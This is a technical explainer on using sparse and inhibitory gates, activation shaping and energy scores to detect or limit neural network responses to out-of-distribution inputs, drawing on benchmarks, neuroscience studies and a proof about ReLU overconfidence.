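# Sparse and inhibitory gating in neural networks as a way to limit responses to out-of-distribution inputs

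## The problem, the mechanisms and how success is measured

Sparse and inhibitory gates are rules that determine, for each input, which units in a neural network pass on their signal and how strongly. A sparse gate leaves only a small share of the units active. An inhibitory gate lowers a unit's output based on the activity of other units or a reference level. One proposed use is to limit a network's response to inputs unlike anything in its training data.

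A network trained to sort inputs into classes will assign a class to almost any input. A classifier of cats and dogs will label a photograph of a truck "cat" or "dog", often with high probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and the network assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. The truck and the noise are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning they come from a different source than the training data. Inputs from the same source are in-distribution (ID).

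### From an image to a probability

An image classifier consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant, and passes the result through a function whose output is called the unit's activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The penultimate layer holds the last activations before the network computes its class scores, and most of the gates that researchers add to trained networks act there.

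If **a** is the list of penultimate activations, the final layer computes **z** = W**a** + **b**, where W is a table of weights and **b** a list of constants. The entries of **z**, one per class, are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities pᵢ are all positive and sum to one, and none of them stands for "none of these". The classifier picks the class with the largest probability, which with ten classes is at least 0.1 however little the image resembles any of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that, because of the exponential, a small addition to one logit can change the probabilities a great deal, so OOD inputs rarely produce an even spread across the classes. For ReLU networks, confidence provably approaches certainty far from the training data.

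Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and horse, and produces the logits (5, 1, 0) for one image. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 152.1, so the probability of "cat" is 148.4 / 152.1, or about 0.98. Another image produces the logits (1.2, 1, 0.8). Their exponentials are about 3.3, 2.7 and 2.2, so "cat" is again the most probable class, but with a probability of only 0.40. Without a further mechanism, the classifier labels both images "cat".

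The simplest intervention is a threshold. The rule "accept the answer only if the top probability exceeds 0.7" keeps the first image and rejects the second. After a rejection, the system can abstain or pass the image to a person. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this top probability, called the maximum softmax probability, as a baseline, and it requires no gate.

The energy score is an alternative that uses the size of the logits as well as the differences between them. It is the logarithm of the summed exponentials:

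energy score = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For (5, 1, 0) the energy score is log 152.1, about 5.02. For (1.2, 1, 0.8) it is about 2.11. A threshold of 3.5 separates the two images, just as the threshold on probability did. The two methods give different results for a third image with logits (1, −3, −4), each 4 lower than the first image's. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so "cat" still has a probability of 0.98. The energy score drops to 1.02, so the threshold of 3.5 rejects the image.

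Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced this score as a replacement for softmax confidence, and they derived the relation between the two:

log (top probability) = (largest logit) − (energy score)

Familiar inputs tend to have a larger top logit and also a higher energy score. Subtracting one from the other cancels part of the evidence, which is why Liu and colleagues call softmax confidence a biased score. They illustrate the point with two real images and a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One image came from CIFAR-10 and the other from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99; the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. (In their notation energy itself has the opposite sign, low for familiar inputs, but their detector applies its threshold to the negated value,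 which is what "energy score" means from here on.)

Ordinary training does not guarantee such a gap. The usual training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. Researchers therefore have to measure whether familiar inputs get higher energy scores.

### OOD inputs, changed inputs and adversarial inputs

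Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work, so they propose one in *OpenOOD v1.5*. A distribution of images and labels is OOD relative to a reference distribution if, for any share of its probability below 100%, some region contains at least that share while the reference distribution has practically no probability there. Their example is a car image given to an animal classifier, which is OOD because the pair "car image, label car" never occurs in the animal data. In practice, image benchmarks count an input as OOD if it belongs to none of the trained classes.

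An input can also belong to a trained class but look different from the training images, such as a blurred photograph or an ink drawing of a dog. Zhang and colleagues call such inputs covariate-shifted ID and count them as in-distribution, since a person asked to sort dogs from cars would still call a blurry dog a dog. This does not quite fit the formal definition. If the training set contained only photographs, ink drawings of dogs would have almost no probability under the training distribution, so a literal reading would make them OOD. The benchmark's rule avoids this difficulty because it depends only on the class.

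Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make the network err. The attacker calculates which small change to each pixel would most reduce the score of the correct class, and applies it. A photo of a dog may look unchanged to a person but be classified as a truck. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reverses this calculation to help detect OOD images. Its method, ODIN, slightly changes each image in the direction that raises its top probability, because this tends to affect ID images more than OOD ones. An attacker can also target the detector instead of the classifier, by altering an OOD image until its score passes the threshold. Good results on ordinary OOD images are therefore weak evidence that a detector can resist attacks.

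### What the gates do and when they enter

Suppose the penultimate layer has five units with activations (6, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5). The table applies the main kinds of gate to them.

| Gate | Rule | Result | Usual time of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | Lower anything above a ceiling of 3 to the ceiling | (3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5) | After training |
| Prune | Set the smallest 60% to zero | (6, 2, 0, 0, 0) | After training |
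| Rescale | Multiply everything by a factor computed from the input | (20.9, 7.0, 3.5, 1.7, 1.7) | After training |
| Keep the top k | Keep the 2 largest, set the rest to zero | (6, 2, 0, 0, 0) | During training |
| Route | Choose a few sub-networks to run | The other sub-networks contribute nothing | During training |
| Respond near stored examples | Make activation fall with distance from a stored example | Depends on the distance | During training |

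Clipping, pruning and rescaling activations are together called activation shaping. Guglielmo and Masana (2026) describe the best-known rules side by side in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*. ReAct clips activations at a percentile of those that ID training data produce, on the premise that OOD inputs often drive some units abnormally high. ASH prunes by setting every activation below a chosen percentile of the same input's activations to zero. Some variants then set the remaining activations to one shared value or rescale them.

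Without pruning any activations, SCALE multiplies each one by exp(r), where r is the sum of all activations divided by the sum of the largest ones. In the example, all the activations sum to 10 and the two largest sum to 8, so r is 1.25 and the factor is about 3.5. The factor is larger when activation is spread over many small units than when the same total is concentrated in a few.

Guglielmo and Masana's own rule, RAS, ranks an input's activations by size and replaces each with the average activation at that rank across ID inputs. The strongest unit, for example, receives the average strongest activation for ID inputs. This lowers some activations and raises others, so RAS is only partly inhibitory and doesn't fit neatly into any of the descriptions above.

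In the table, pruning the smallest 60% of five units gives the same numbers as keeping the top two. The main difference is that designers usually build the top-k rule, or k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), into the network before training, so all the weights adapt to it. Routing selects whole sub-networks instead of individual units. In a mixture of experts (MoE), a small component called the router scores many sub-networks for each input and sends the input to the few with the highest scores.

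A gate tied to a stored example responds according to the distance d between the input's features and that example. A typical unit outputs exp(−d²), so its activation is 1 at distance 0, 0.37 at distance 1, and about 0.0001 at distance 3. When an input is far from every stored example, all the units in the layer output nearly zero.

That last property is rarer than it may seem. A top-k rule always keeps k units active, however weak their activations, and a router that must choose two sub-networks will choose two even for random noise. These gates compare units with one another, as softmax compares classes. A ceiling set from in-distribution (ID) data and a distance from a stored example both use an outside reference. A ceiling leaves weak activations unchanged, so only the distance rule pushes the layer towards silence when an input is strange.

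When the gate is added can also affect accuracy. A gate added during training may change which ID inputs the network classifies correctly. A gate added afterwards can be used only to compute the score, while the original network labels any accepted input. Liang and colleagues recommend this separation for ODIN. The drawbacks are that the remaining weights never adapted to the gate and that somebody has to choose its ceiling or percentile.

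Sparse activation differs from weight pruning. Pruning removes some of the fixed connections between units, so the same connections are missing for every input. Sparse activation varies from input to input. For example, images of a dog and a truck may each leave 90% of the units at zero while using different units. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (Sun, 2023) presents ReAct, which truncates activations, and DICE, which keeps only the final-layer weights that contribute most to the class scores. Because DICE applies the same mask to every input, it is not a gate in the strict sense, though researchers often test it alongside ReAct and ASH.

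### A smaller response, a better score and a correct answer

Claims that a gate "helps with OOD inputs" can refer to quite different results. The weakest is that the network responds less, which does not necessarily make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. Suppose a gate halves every logit in the three-class example. The unfamiliar image's logits fall from (1.2, 1, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), and its energy score falls from 2.11 to 1.60. The familiar image's score also falls, from 5.02 to 2.70. The old threshold of 3.5 now rejects both images, and the gap between their scores has shrunk from 2.9 to 1.1.

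Detection needs a score that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than before, whether the network's responses are high or low. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise images had an average top probability of 91%, but a randomly chosen real digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

A network should also stay correct on changed inputs. If the input is a blurry image of a dog, the network should still answer "dog". A gate that silences the network does harm here, even though it reduces the response to an unusual input, and rejecting the image is also an error. Zhang and colleagues found that current detectors often make this error. On their largest benchmark, most lost more than ten points of separation when changed images of known classes counted as familiar. An experiment on a gate therefore has to report accuracy on such images separately,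 because no detection score measures it.

### AUROC and FPR95

Most papers on OOD detection report two metrics. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

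If five ID inputs have energy scores of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 4, and five OOD inputs have scores of 7.5, 5, 3, 2 and 1, there are 25 possible pairs of one ID and one OOD input. The ID inputs at 9 and 8 score higher than all five OOD inputs, those at 7 and 6 score higher than four each, and the one at 4 scores higher than three. The ID input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%.

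For FPR95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the ID inputs. With only five, that means all of them, so the threshold is 4. Two OOD inputs, at 7.5 and 5, score above it, so FPR95 is 2 out of 5, or 40%. If the lowest-scoring ID input moved from 4 to 5.5, AUROC would rise to 88% and FPR95 would halve to 20%. FPR95 depends heavily on the least typical ID inputs, and a method can look much better on one measure than on the other.

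Neither number depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector has an FPR95 of 40%. It rejects 60 of the OOD inputs and 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, so 495 of its 555 rejections are false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore warn that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other.

Published FPR95 values also follow two different definitions, because the "95%" refers to the positive group and researchers disagree about which group that is. Liang and colleagues call ID inputs positive, as do *OpenOOD* (2022) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Zhang and colleagues call OOD inputs positive. They set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs, then measure the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected. In the ten-input example, the detector would have to reject everything up to 7.5,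 including the ID inputs at 7, 6 and 4, and the result would be 60% instead of 40%.

According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), studies cite one another but switch between the two versions without explanation. Some papers omit the definition, according to *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023). AUROC avoids this problem because swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show. It is therefore safer to compare across papers.

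### The OpenOOD v1.5 protocol

Results are comparable only if researchers use the same images and the same networks. Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark supplies both. It has four ID sets, each with a near-OOD group of images that resemble the trained classes or are hard to tell from them, and a far-OOD group of images that clearly differ.

| ID set | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
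| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | ResNet-18 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | ResNet-18 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ResNet-18 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ResNet-50 |

CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 covers 200 of those classes and requires less computation. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, a standard design for images, with 18 and 50 layers. For the three smaller ID sets, Zhang and colleagues trained each network three times and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K, they tested pretrained versions of ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, which process an image as a sequence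 of patches.

The near-OOD and far-OOD groups for CIFAR are based on image content. CIFAR-100 shows objects, as CIFAR-10 does, while MNIST and SVHN show digits, Textures shows surface patterns and Places365 shows scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because the collections overlapped. They judged that ImageNet's 1,000 classes were too varied for content to give a clear dividing line, so they sorted its OOD sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. They classed SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories) and NINCO (5,879 images picked by hand) as near-OOD because both proved difficult. The finding that near-OOD is harder on ImageNet is therefore partly true by construction, since "near" there partly means "difficult for the detectors of 2023".

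Many gates have a setting to choose, such as ReAct's ceiling or ASH's percentile. Earlier studies often chose it using the test images. OpenOOD v1.5 selects the setting with the best AUROC on separate validation images: 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR sets and 1,763 from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet sets. This is an improvement, but the test is still not fully blind, because the validation images come from collections that also supply test images.

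The two ImageNet benchmarks also have a version that Zhang and colleagues call full-spectrum, which adds altered images of known classes and counts them as in-distribution. These images come from ImageNet-C (blur, noise and other corruptions, 15 types at five severities), ImageNet-R (images in other styles) and ImageNet-V2 (a fresh sample of photographs). To score well, a detector must rank a corrupted image of a known class, such as a dog, as more familiar than a clean image of an unknown object.

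The choice of networks matters particularly for gates. Guglielmo and Masana note that the networks in all four standard set-ups apply a rectifying function in the penultimate layer, so no activation there is negative. Many newer networks, including vision transformers, allow negative activations in that layer. SCALE's ratio assumes that the largest activations make up only part of a positive total, and negative values can break that assumption.

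## Evidence from brains and from networks that copy their inhibitory circuits

In simulations and many recordings of sensory cortex, inhibition builds up against familiar stimuli, and unfamiliar ones evoke the larger response. This is the opposite of a gate that damps responses to unfamiliar inputs. Artificial networks that copy cortical inhibition have instead shown higher accuracy on noisy or altered inputs from known classes.

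### How inhibition makes cortical activity sparse

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An excitatory neuron makes the neurons it connects to more likely to spike, and an inhibitory neuron makes them less likely to. In feed-forward inhibition, an incoming signal excites both a group of neurons and the inhibitory neurons that suppress that group. In lateral inhibition, active excitatory neurons excite inhibitory neurons, which suppress the active neurons' neighbours. In *Canonical circuit computations for computer vision*, Schmid, Jarvers and Neumann (2023) count feed-forward, lateral and feedback interactions among the general principles of processing in mammals.

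Suppose three excitatory neurons receive inputs of 10, 6 and 5, and feed-forward inhibition subtracts 30% of the total input from each. The total is 21, so each neuron loses 6.3. The first keeps 3.7, and the other two fall silent because firing rates cannot be negative, which makes the activity sparse. If the stimulus is half as strong, the inputs are 5, 3 and 2.5, each neuron loses 3.15, and again only the first stays active, at 1.85.

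Inhibition of this kind favours the most strongly activated neurons, as the engineered k-WTA rule does, and makes activity sparse for familiar and unfamiliar stimuli alike. A circuit can respond differently to the two only if its inhibition changes with experience.

### Inhibition that grows with familiarity

In *The generation of cortical novelty responses through inhibitory plasticity*, Schulz, Miehl and colleagues (2021) simulated a network of 4,000 excitatory and 1,000 inhibitory neurons. Each stimulus drove its own subset of both types. The synapses (connections) among excitatory neurons, and those from inhibitory to excitatory neurons, changed strength according to the timing of spikes in the two connected neurons.

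Schulz and colleagues first used repeated stimulation to organise the network's random connections into assemblies, groups of strongly connected excitatory neurons that respond to the same stimulus. They then showed the network a sequence of three stimuli, A, B and C, many times. In the second-to-last repetition, they replaced C with a new stimulus, N. Average excitatory activity was high at the start, settled to a baseline after about 15 repetitions, and jumped when N appeared. N caused a jump after as few as four repetitions of the sequence.

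Changes in the inhibitory synapses caused this pattern. Whenever A appeared, the neurons in its assembly fired rapidly and the inhibitory synapses onto them grew stronger, so those neurons were more inhibited the next time A appeared. The assembly for N had built up little inhibition and responded about as strongly as the others had at the start. Strong inhibitory feedback kept most other neurons quiet throughout, so activity stayed sparse.

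Swapping B and C produced no jump in the network's response, since both assemblies had already adapted. When Schulz and colleagues shuffled the familiar stimuli, N still evoked a large response. The response therefore depended on how often a stimulus had appeared, not on its place in the sequence. Novelty in this sense is close to being outside the training distribution. A fainter N produced a smaller jump.

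The inhibition had to be specific to the stimulus. In another simulation, stimuli A and B drove the same excitatory neurons but partly different inhibitory ones. After many presentations of A, the response to A fell while the response to B remained high. This difference disappeared when the inhibitory neurons had no stimulus preferences.

It is uncertain how well the simulation describes real cortex. In mice, the novelty response approached its full size with a time constant of about three repetitions, compared with about nine in the model. A large share of neurons in mouse recordings also responded to a novel stimulus, whereas the model's response stayed sparse. Schulz and colleagues obtained a dense response in the model by suppressing the inhibitory neurons while the new stimulus was present. Their mechanism also requires inhibitory synapses to change quickly, and nobody knows whether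 those in sensory cortex change fast enough. They cite some supporting evidence from recordings of mouse auditory cortex, in which the most strongly adapted neurons also received the most inhibition.

### Novelty as a prediction error

Predictive coding offers another explanation of why novel stimuli evoke larger responses. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its input, and some neurons signal the difference between the prediction and what arrives. Li, Tang and Bogacz (2025), in *Predictive Coding Model Detects Novelty on Different Levels of Representation Hierarchy*, tested whether these error neurons could also detect novelty. In their simplest model, neuron i has activity xᵢ and an error

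εᵢ = xᵢ − Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ − νᵢ

where W holds the learned weights with which the other neurons predict it, and νᵢ is a learned constant. Training reduces an energy equal to half the sum of the squared errors. This energy is high for unfamiliar inputs, unlike the energy score used with classifiers, which is high for familiar ones.

Suppose two neurons always fire equally for familiar images, and each has learned to predict the other with a weight of 1 and a constant of zero. The pattern (2, 2) produces no error, while (2, 0) produces errors of 2 and −2, so its energy is 4. Inhibition subtracts the predictable part of the input.

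In Li and colleagues' model, error activity declined as they repeated an image, much as the activity of some real neurons does. They also compared the model with a classic experiment in which people viewed 10,000 images and then picked the familiar image from a pair 83% of the time. The model matched human accuracy on small natural photographs. Several rival memory models did much worse on images with correlated pixels, and their error rates approached chance as the number of images grew.

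In a version with several layers, the lowest layer detected new arrangements of pixels and the higher layers detected new objects. Measuring novelty only at the lowest layer would therefore flag a blurred photograph of a dog, even though a classifier should still label it.

At least one other theory besides predictive coding predicts unusual responses to new inputs. Sihn and Kim (2022), in *Spatio-Temporally Efficient Coding Assigns Functions to Hierarchical Structures of the Visual System*, object that predictive coding's error neurons remain hypothetical and that evidence for error responses is limited in some conditions. They trained a network without such neurons to keep its responses steady over time while varying them as much as possible between images. This network also responded differently to inputs it had not learned, so a novelty response in a recording is not enough to identify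 the mechanism that produced it.

### What recordings of familiarity show

In *Repeated passive visual experience modulates spontaneous and non-familiar stimuli-evoked neural activity* (2023), Niraula, Hauser and colleagues followed the same 561 neurons in the visual cortex of ten mice, using a fluorescent signal that rises when neurons fire. The mice watched a striped pattern tilted at 45° for eight days. Afterwards, the average response to that pattern had fallen, while average responses to other angles and to natural images had not. Among neurons with a clear preferred angle, the share preferring angles near 45° dropped from 23% to 15%.

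Some neurons responded more strongly to the less familiar stimuli. Niraula and colleagues attribute this to competition between inputs, in which other patterns can gain influence over a neuron when the familiar pattern evokes less activity. Their recordings don't isolate inhibition as the cause. Niraula and colleagues also note that earlier studies disagreed. Some found larger electrical responses to a familiar pattern, and studies with fluorescent signals variously found an increase, a decrease or no change.

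"Unfamiliar" also has a narrower meaning in these experiments than in most OOD benchmarks. A striped pattern at a new angle still activates neurons tuned to that angle, whereas a classifier's features may fit an image from an untrained class poorly.

### Distractors that keep returning

Research on memory in mice seems at first to support the idea that inhibition removes unwanted input. During rest, the hippocampus, a region important for memory, replays patterns of activity from recent experience in short bursts called sharp-wave ripples. Liao, Terada and colleagues (2024), in *Inhibitory plasticity supports replay generalization in the hippocampus*, investigated why some striking stimuli are missing from this replay.

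*Neuroscientists discover biological mechanism that helps the brain ignore irrelevant information* (Dolan, 2025) describes three models of the process, ranging from detailed simulated neurons to an abstract network of on-off units. The models received sequences in which places followed a stable order and sensory cues appeared at random. Synapses between neurons that were active together, including inhibitory synapses, grew stronger. Replay then preserved the sequence of places and left out the random cues. Without changes at the inhibitory synapses, replay was noisy and disorganised.

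Liao and colleagues also tested the prediction in living mice. They created artificial "distractor cells" by using light to activate a small group of hippocampal neurons whenever a random cue appeared. These cells were less active during later replay, as the models had predicted, and they interpret this as a build-up of inhibition. Dolan reports as an experimental finding that cue-responsive cells received stronger inhibition than cells that represent places, but the data files published with the paper list this difference in synaptic strength under the model. The test with light is therefore the clearer evidence from animals.

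This result is consistent with the novelty responses in cortex, because the distractors were familiar, though unpredictable. Dolan explains that a distractor accumulated more inhibition the more often it occurred in different contexts. In both Schulz's and Liao's models, inhibition grows onto neurons that fire repeatedly, so a stimulus that appears for the first time is only weakly inhibited. Places recur in a stable order, which strengthens the excitatory connections between their neurons and can keep those neurons active in replay despite the added inhibition. Random cues gain no such support because they recur without a stable order.

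Novelty responses occur while an animal perceives a stimulus, and the hippocampal filter acts later, on what the brain replays. The animal can therefore learn from a strong first response, which the filter can discard if no pattern emerges. A classifier that receives an OOD image for the first time is like an animal meeting a new stimulus. An inhibitory rule copied from either model could suppress a particular kind of unwanted input only after repeated exposure to it. The biological evidence thus supports using a large response to detect novelty more than it supports suppressing that response.

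### A soft winner-take-all filter

Engineers can copy a circuit and use it for a different purpose. In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Iqbal, Mahmood and Stuart modelled four classes of inhibitory neuron in the upper layers of mouse visual cortex. Their circuit performs a soft winner-take-all computation, which amplifies strong inputs and weakens the others without silencing them. For example, a soft rule might turn activations of (6, 2, 1) into (7, 1, 0.3), whereas a k-WTA rule with k = 2 would produce (6, 2, 0).

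Iqbal and colleagues placed the circuit before a vision transformer as a filter on the image. They tested the combination on digits from datasets not used in training, and on labeling each region of night-time street scenes. Accuracy on unseen data rose by up to about 20% without extra training data, and training needed less computation. They attribute the reduced computation to the filter's emphasis on salient features.

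The 20% figure is the largest gain, not an average. The benefit that Iqbal and colleagues call out-of-distribution generalisation is correct answers on changed inputs, not rejection of unfamiliar ones. Stronger responses to salient features could help the network read a 7 from another dataset but also make it harder to reject a letter, which has salient strokes too.

In *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex*, Chen, Scherr and Maass (2022) built a network from extensive anatomical and physiological data and found that it performed several visual tasks with high robustness to noise. Because the model copies many features of cortex at once, its robustness cannot be attributed to inhibition alone.

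### Conductance gating in spiking networks

Bai, Wang and Yu (2025), in *A Brain-Inspired Gating Mechanism Unlocks Robust Computation in Spiking Neural Networks*, a paper presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, built a gate into each neuron. Their starting point was the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. Its voltage rises with incoming spikes, leaks away at a fixed rate, and triggers a spike on reaching a threshold. In their Dynamic Gated Neuron (DGN), the leak changes with the input:

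dV/dt = −(g + Σᵢ CᵢDᵢ)V + Σᵢ WᵢDᵢ

V is the voltage, g the fixed leak, and Dᵢ a fading trace of recent spikes from source i. The learned weight Wᵢ sets how much that source drives the voltage, and the learned weight Cᵢ sets how much it increases the leak. If every Cᵢ is zero, the leak stays fixed at g.

If we ignore spikes, the voltage of a neuron with one source, g = 1, W = 2 and C = 1 settles at 2D / (1 + D). An input of 1 gives a voltage of 1, and an input of 3 gives 1.5. With a fixed leak, the voltages would be 2 and 6. As the input grows, the gated voltage gradually approaches 2 but never reaches it.

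The gate also reduces the effect of noise. Bai and colleagues derived the variance of the voltage when small random fluctuations are added to a steady input. For the example neuron, with an average input of 1 and noise of strength 1, their formulas give a variance of 0.25 with the gate and 2 without it. Part of the reduction comes from the larger leak, and the rest comes from cancellation, because a random rise in input increases both the drive and the leak. The derivation assumes small fluctuations around a known input, so it does not cover new kinds of input.

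Bai and colleagues trained networks on clean recordings of spoken digits from two datasets, TIDIGITS and SHD, then added spikes, removed spikes or applied adversarial attacks. The table gives some of their accuracies, in per cent. An LSTM is an older type of recurrent network with engineered gates, and PGD is an attack that alters the input in several small steps.

| Data and network | Clean | Spikes added | Spikes removed | PGD attack |
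|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIDIGITS, feed-forward LIF | 97.0 | 46.8 | 93.7 | 15.4 |
| TIDIGITS, feed-forward DGN | 98.6 | 95.3 | 93.7 | 86.8 |
| SHD, recurrent LSTM | 86.9 | 41.6 | 64.6 | 32.0 |
| SHD, recurrent DGN | 87.8 | 79.0 | 61.9 | 66.1 |

The gate helped most when the noise added spikes. When spikes were missing, the DGN only tied with the LIF network on TIDIGITS and did slightly worse than the LSTM on SHD. This fits the mechanism, since a leak that grows with the input can counter excess activity but cannot restore a lost signal. As with the soft winner-take-all filter, the tests measured accuracy on known classes. A smooth ceiling on each neuron's voltage limits its response, but the tests do not show whether the network would respond less to a sound outside its trained classes, or whether a score could detect that sound.

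The attack results deserve more caution than the noise results. On TIDIGITS, a single-step attack reduced the recurrent LIF network's accuracy to 26.6%, while a four-step PGD attack with the same limit on the total change left it at 61.8%. An attack with more steps should normally do at least as much damage. PGD's step size (0.01) was also larger than the total change allowed (0.003), so the attack may have been poorly tuned.

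## Mathematical results on responses far from the training data

A proof can cover every input beyond some distance from the training data, whereas an experiment tests a gate only on chosen inputs. In ordinary ReLU networks, confidence rises towards certainty along almost every straight path away from the origin. Top-k gates do not prevent this rise, clipping limits how high it goes, and units that respond only near stored examples eliminate it.

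### Why ReLU networks become certain

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a theorem about networks with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers, ReLU activations and a linear final layer. Such a network is piecewise affine. Its input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region the logits follow one formula:

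**z** = V**x** + **a**

V and **a** stay fixed throughout a region because a ReLU unit either passes its signal unchanged or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network is a chain of weighted sums, which reduces to a single weighted sum.

According to the theorem, if V has no two identical rows in any region, then for almost any input **x**, the probability of some class at t**x** tends to 1 as the factor t grows. "Almost any" means that the exceptions have zero volume.

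The proof has two steps. The points t**x** form a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it, and since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one of them for good. In that last region, the logit of class k is t(**v**ₖ·**x**) + aₖ, where **v**ₖ is row k of V. The class with the largest **v**ₖ·**x** pulls ahead of every other class at a constant rate. Its probability is

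p = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap))

where the sum runs over the other classes and "gap" is its lead over each. As the gaps grow without limit, p tends to 1.

Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs using a single number x, and its training inputs lie between −1 and 3. Its two hidden units are the dog logit, max(0, x − 1), and the cat logit, max(0, 1 − x). They divide the inputs into two regions, one on each side of x = 1. To the right, the cat logit is zero and the dog logit is x − 1.

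| x | Dog logit | Cat logit | Probability of "dog" | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 0.993 | 5.01 |
| 11 | 10 | 0 | 0.99995 | 10.00 |

The top probability never exceeds 0.88 within the training range, and it rises with each step beyond x = 3. The energy score is misleading in the same way here, since it ranks x = 11 as more familiar than any training input. In other networks, every logit may fall along the ray. The energy score then falls too, but the top probability still tends to 1.

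Dividing all the logits by a constant, as ODIN does, only moves the effect to larger inputs. With a constant of 10, the example classifier reaches a confidence of 0.99995 at x = 101 instead of x = 11. Hein and colleagues note that a confidence threshold does not catch these inputs either.

The theorem fails in directions where two classes tie for the fastest-rising logit, because softmax then divides the probability between them. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) consider ties in every outer region highly unlikely, since nothing in training enforces them.

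Pixel values have a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, so an image can't be scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. To test how much this matters, they multiplied images of random noise until the network's top probability reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still had a top probability above 95%, so the method also finds overconfident predictions on valid images.

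### Which gates escape the theorem

The following derivation extends Hein and colleagues' lemma to top-k gates, which they do not discuss. The extended result is not a published theorem.

Before the gate, each unit's activation is affine on each of finitely many convex regions. Within a region, the difference between two units' activations is also affine, so a flat boundary separates the inputs where one is larger from those where the other is. The n(n − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons in a layer of n units therefore cut each region into finitely many convex pieces. Within each piece, the same k units have the largest activations. The gate multiplies those k activations by one and the rest by zero, so the network remains affine there. Repeating this argument for each layer shows that the whole network is affine on each of finitely many convex pieces.

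Top-k selection makes the output jump where one winner replaces another, but the proof does not require continuity. Far enough along a ray, inputs remain in one linear region, where the winners no longer change and the gaps between logits grow. The proof still requires that no two classes have identical rows in that region's weight matrix. A very small k could violate this condition if two classes gave equal weight to all the winners.

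Sparse activity can therefore still be very strong. If a layer without constants has activations (6, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5) for one input, it has (60, 20, 10, 5, 5) for an input ten times as large in the same region. A gate that keeps only the top two activations leaves (60, 20), which total 80, while the whole ungated layer totaled 10 for the original input. In the cat and dog classifier, at most one hidden unit is active for any input, so a top-1 gate would not change the table.

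Percentile pruning that keeps a fixed number of units works the same way. Far along a ray, SCALE's ratio r approaches a constant of at least 1, so SCALE multiplies the growing activations by exp(r), which is at least 2.7.

Clipping behaves differently. If the penultimate activations aₘ all lie between 0 and a ceiling c, the gap between classes i and j is

zᵢ − zⱼ = (bᵢ − bⱼ) + Σₘ (Wᵢₘ − Wⱼₘ)aₘ

The gap is at most (bᵢ − bⱼ) plus c times the sum of the positive weight differences. It reaches this maximum when every unit that favours class i is at c and every other unit outputs zero. Once every active unit has reached the ceiling, moving further does not change the output. The rows of V are then all zero and therefore identical, a case the theorem excludes.

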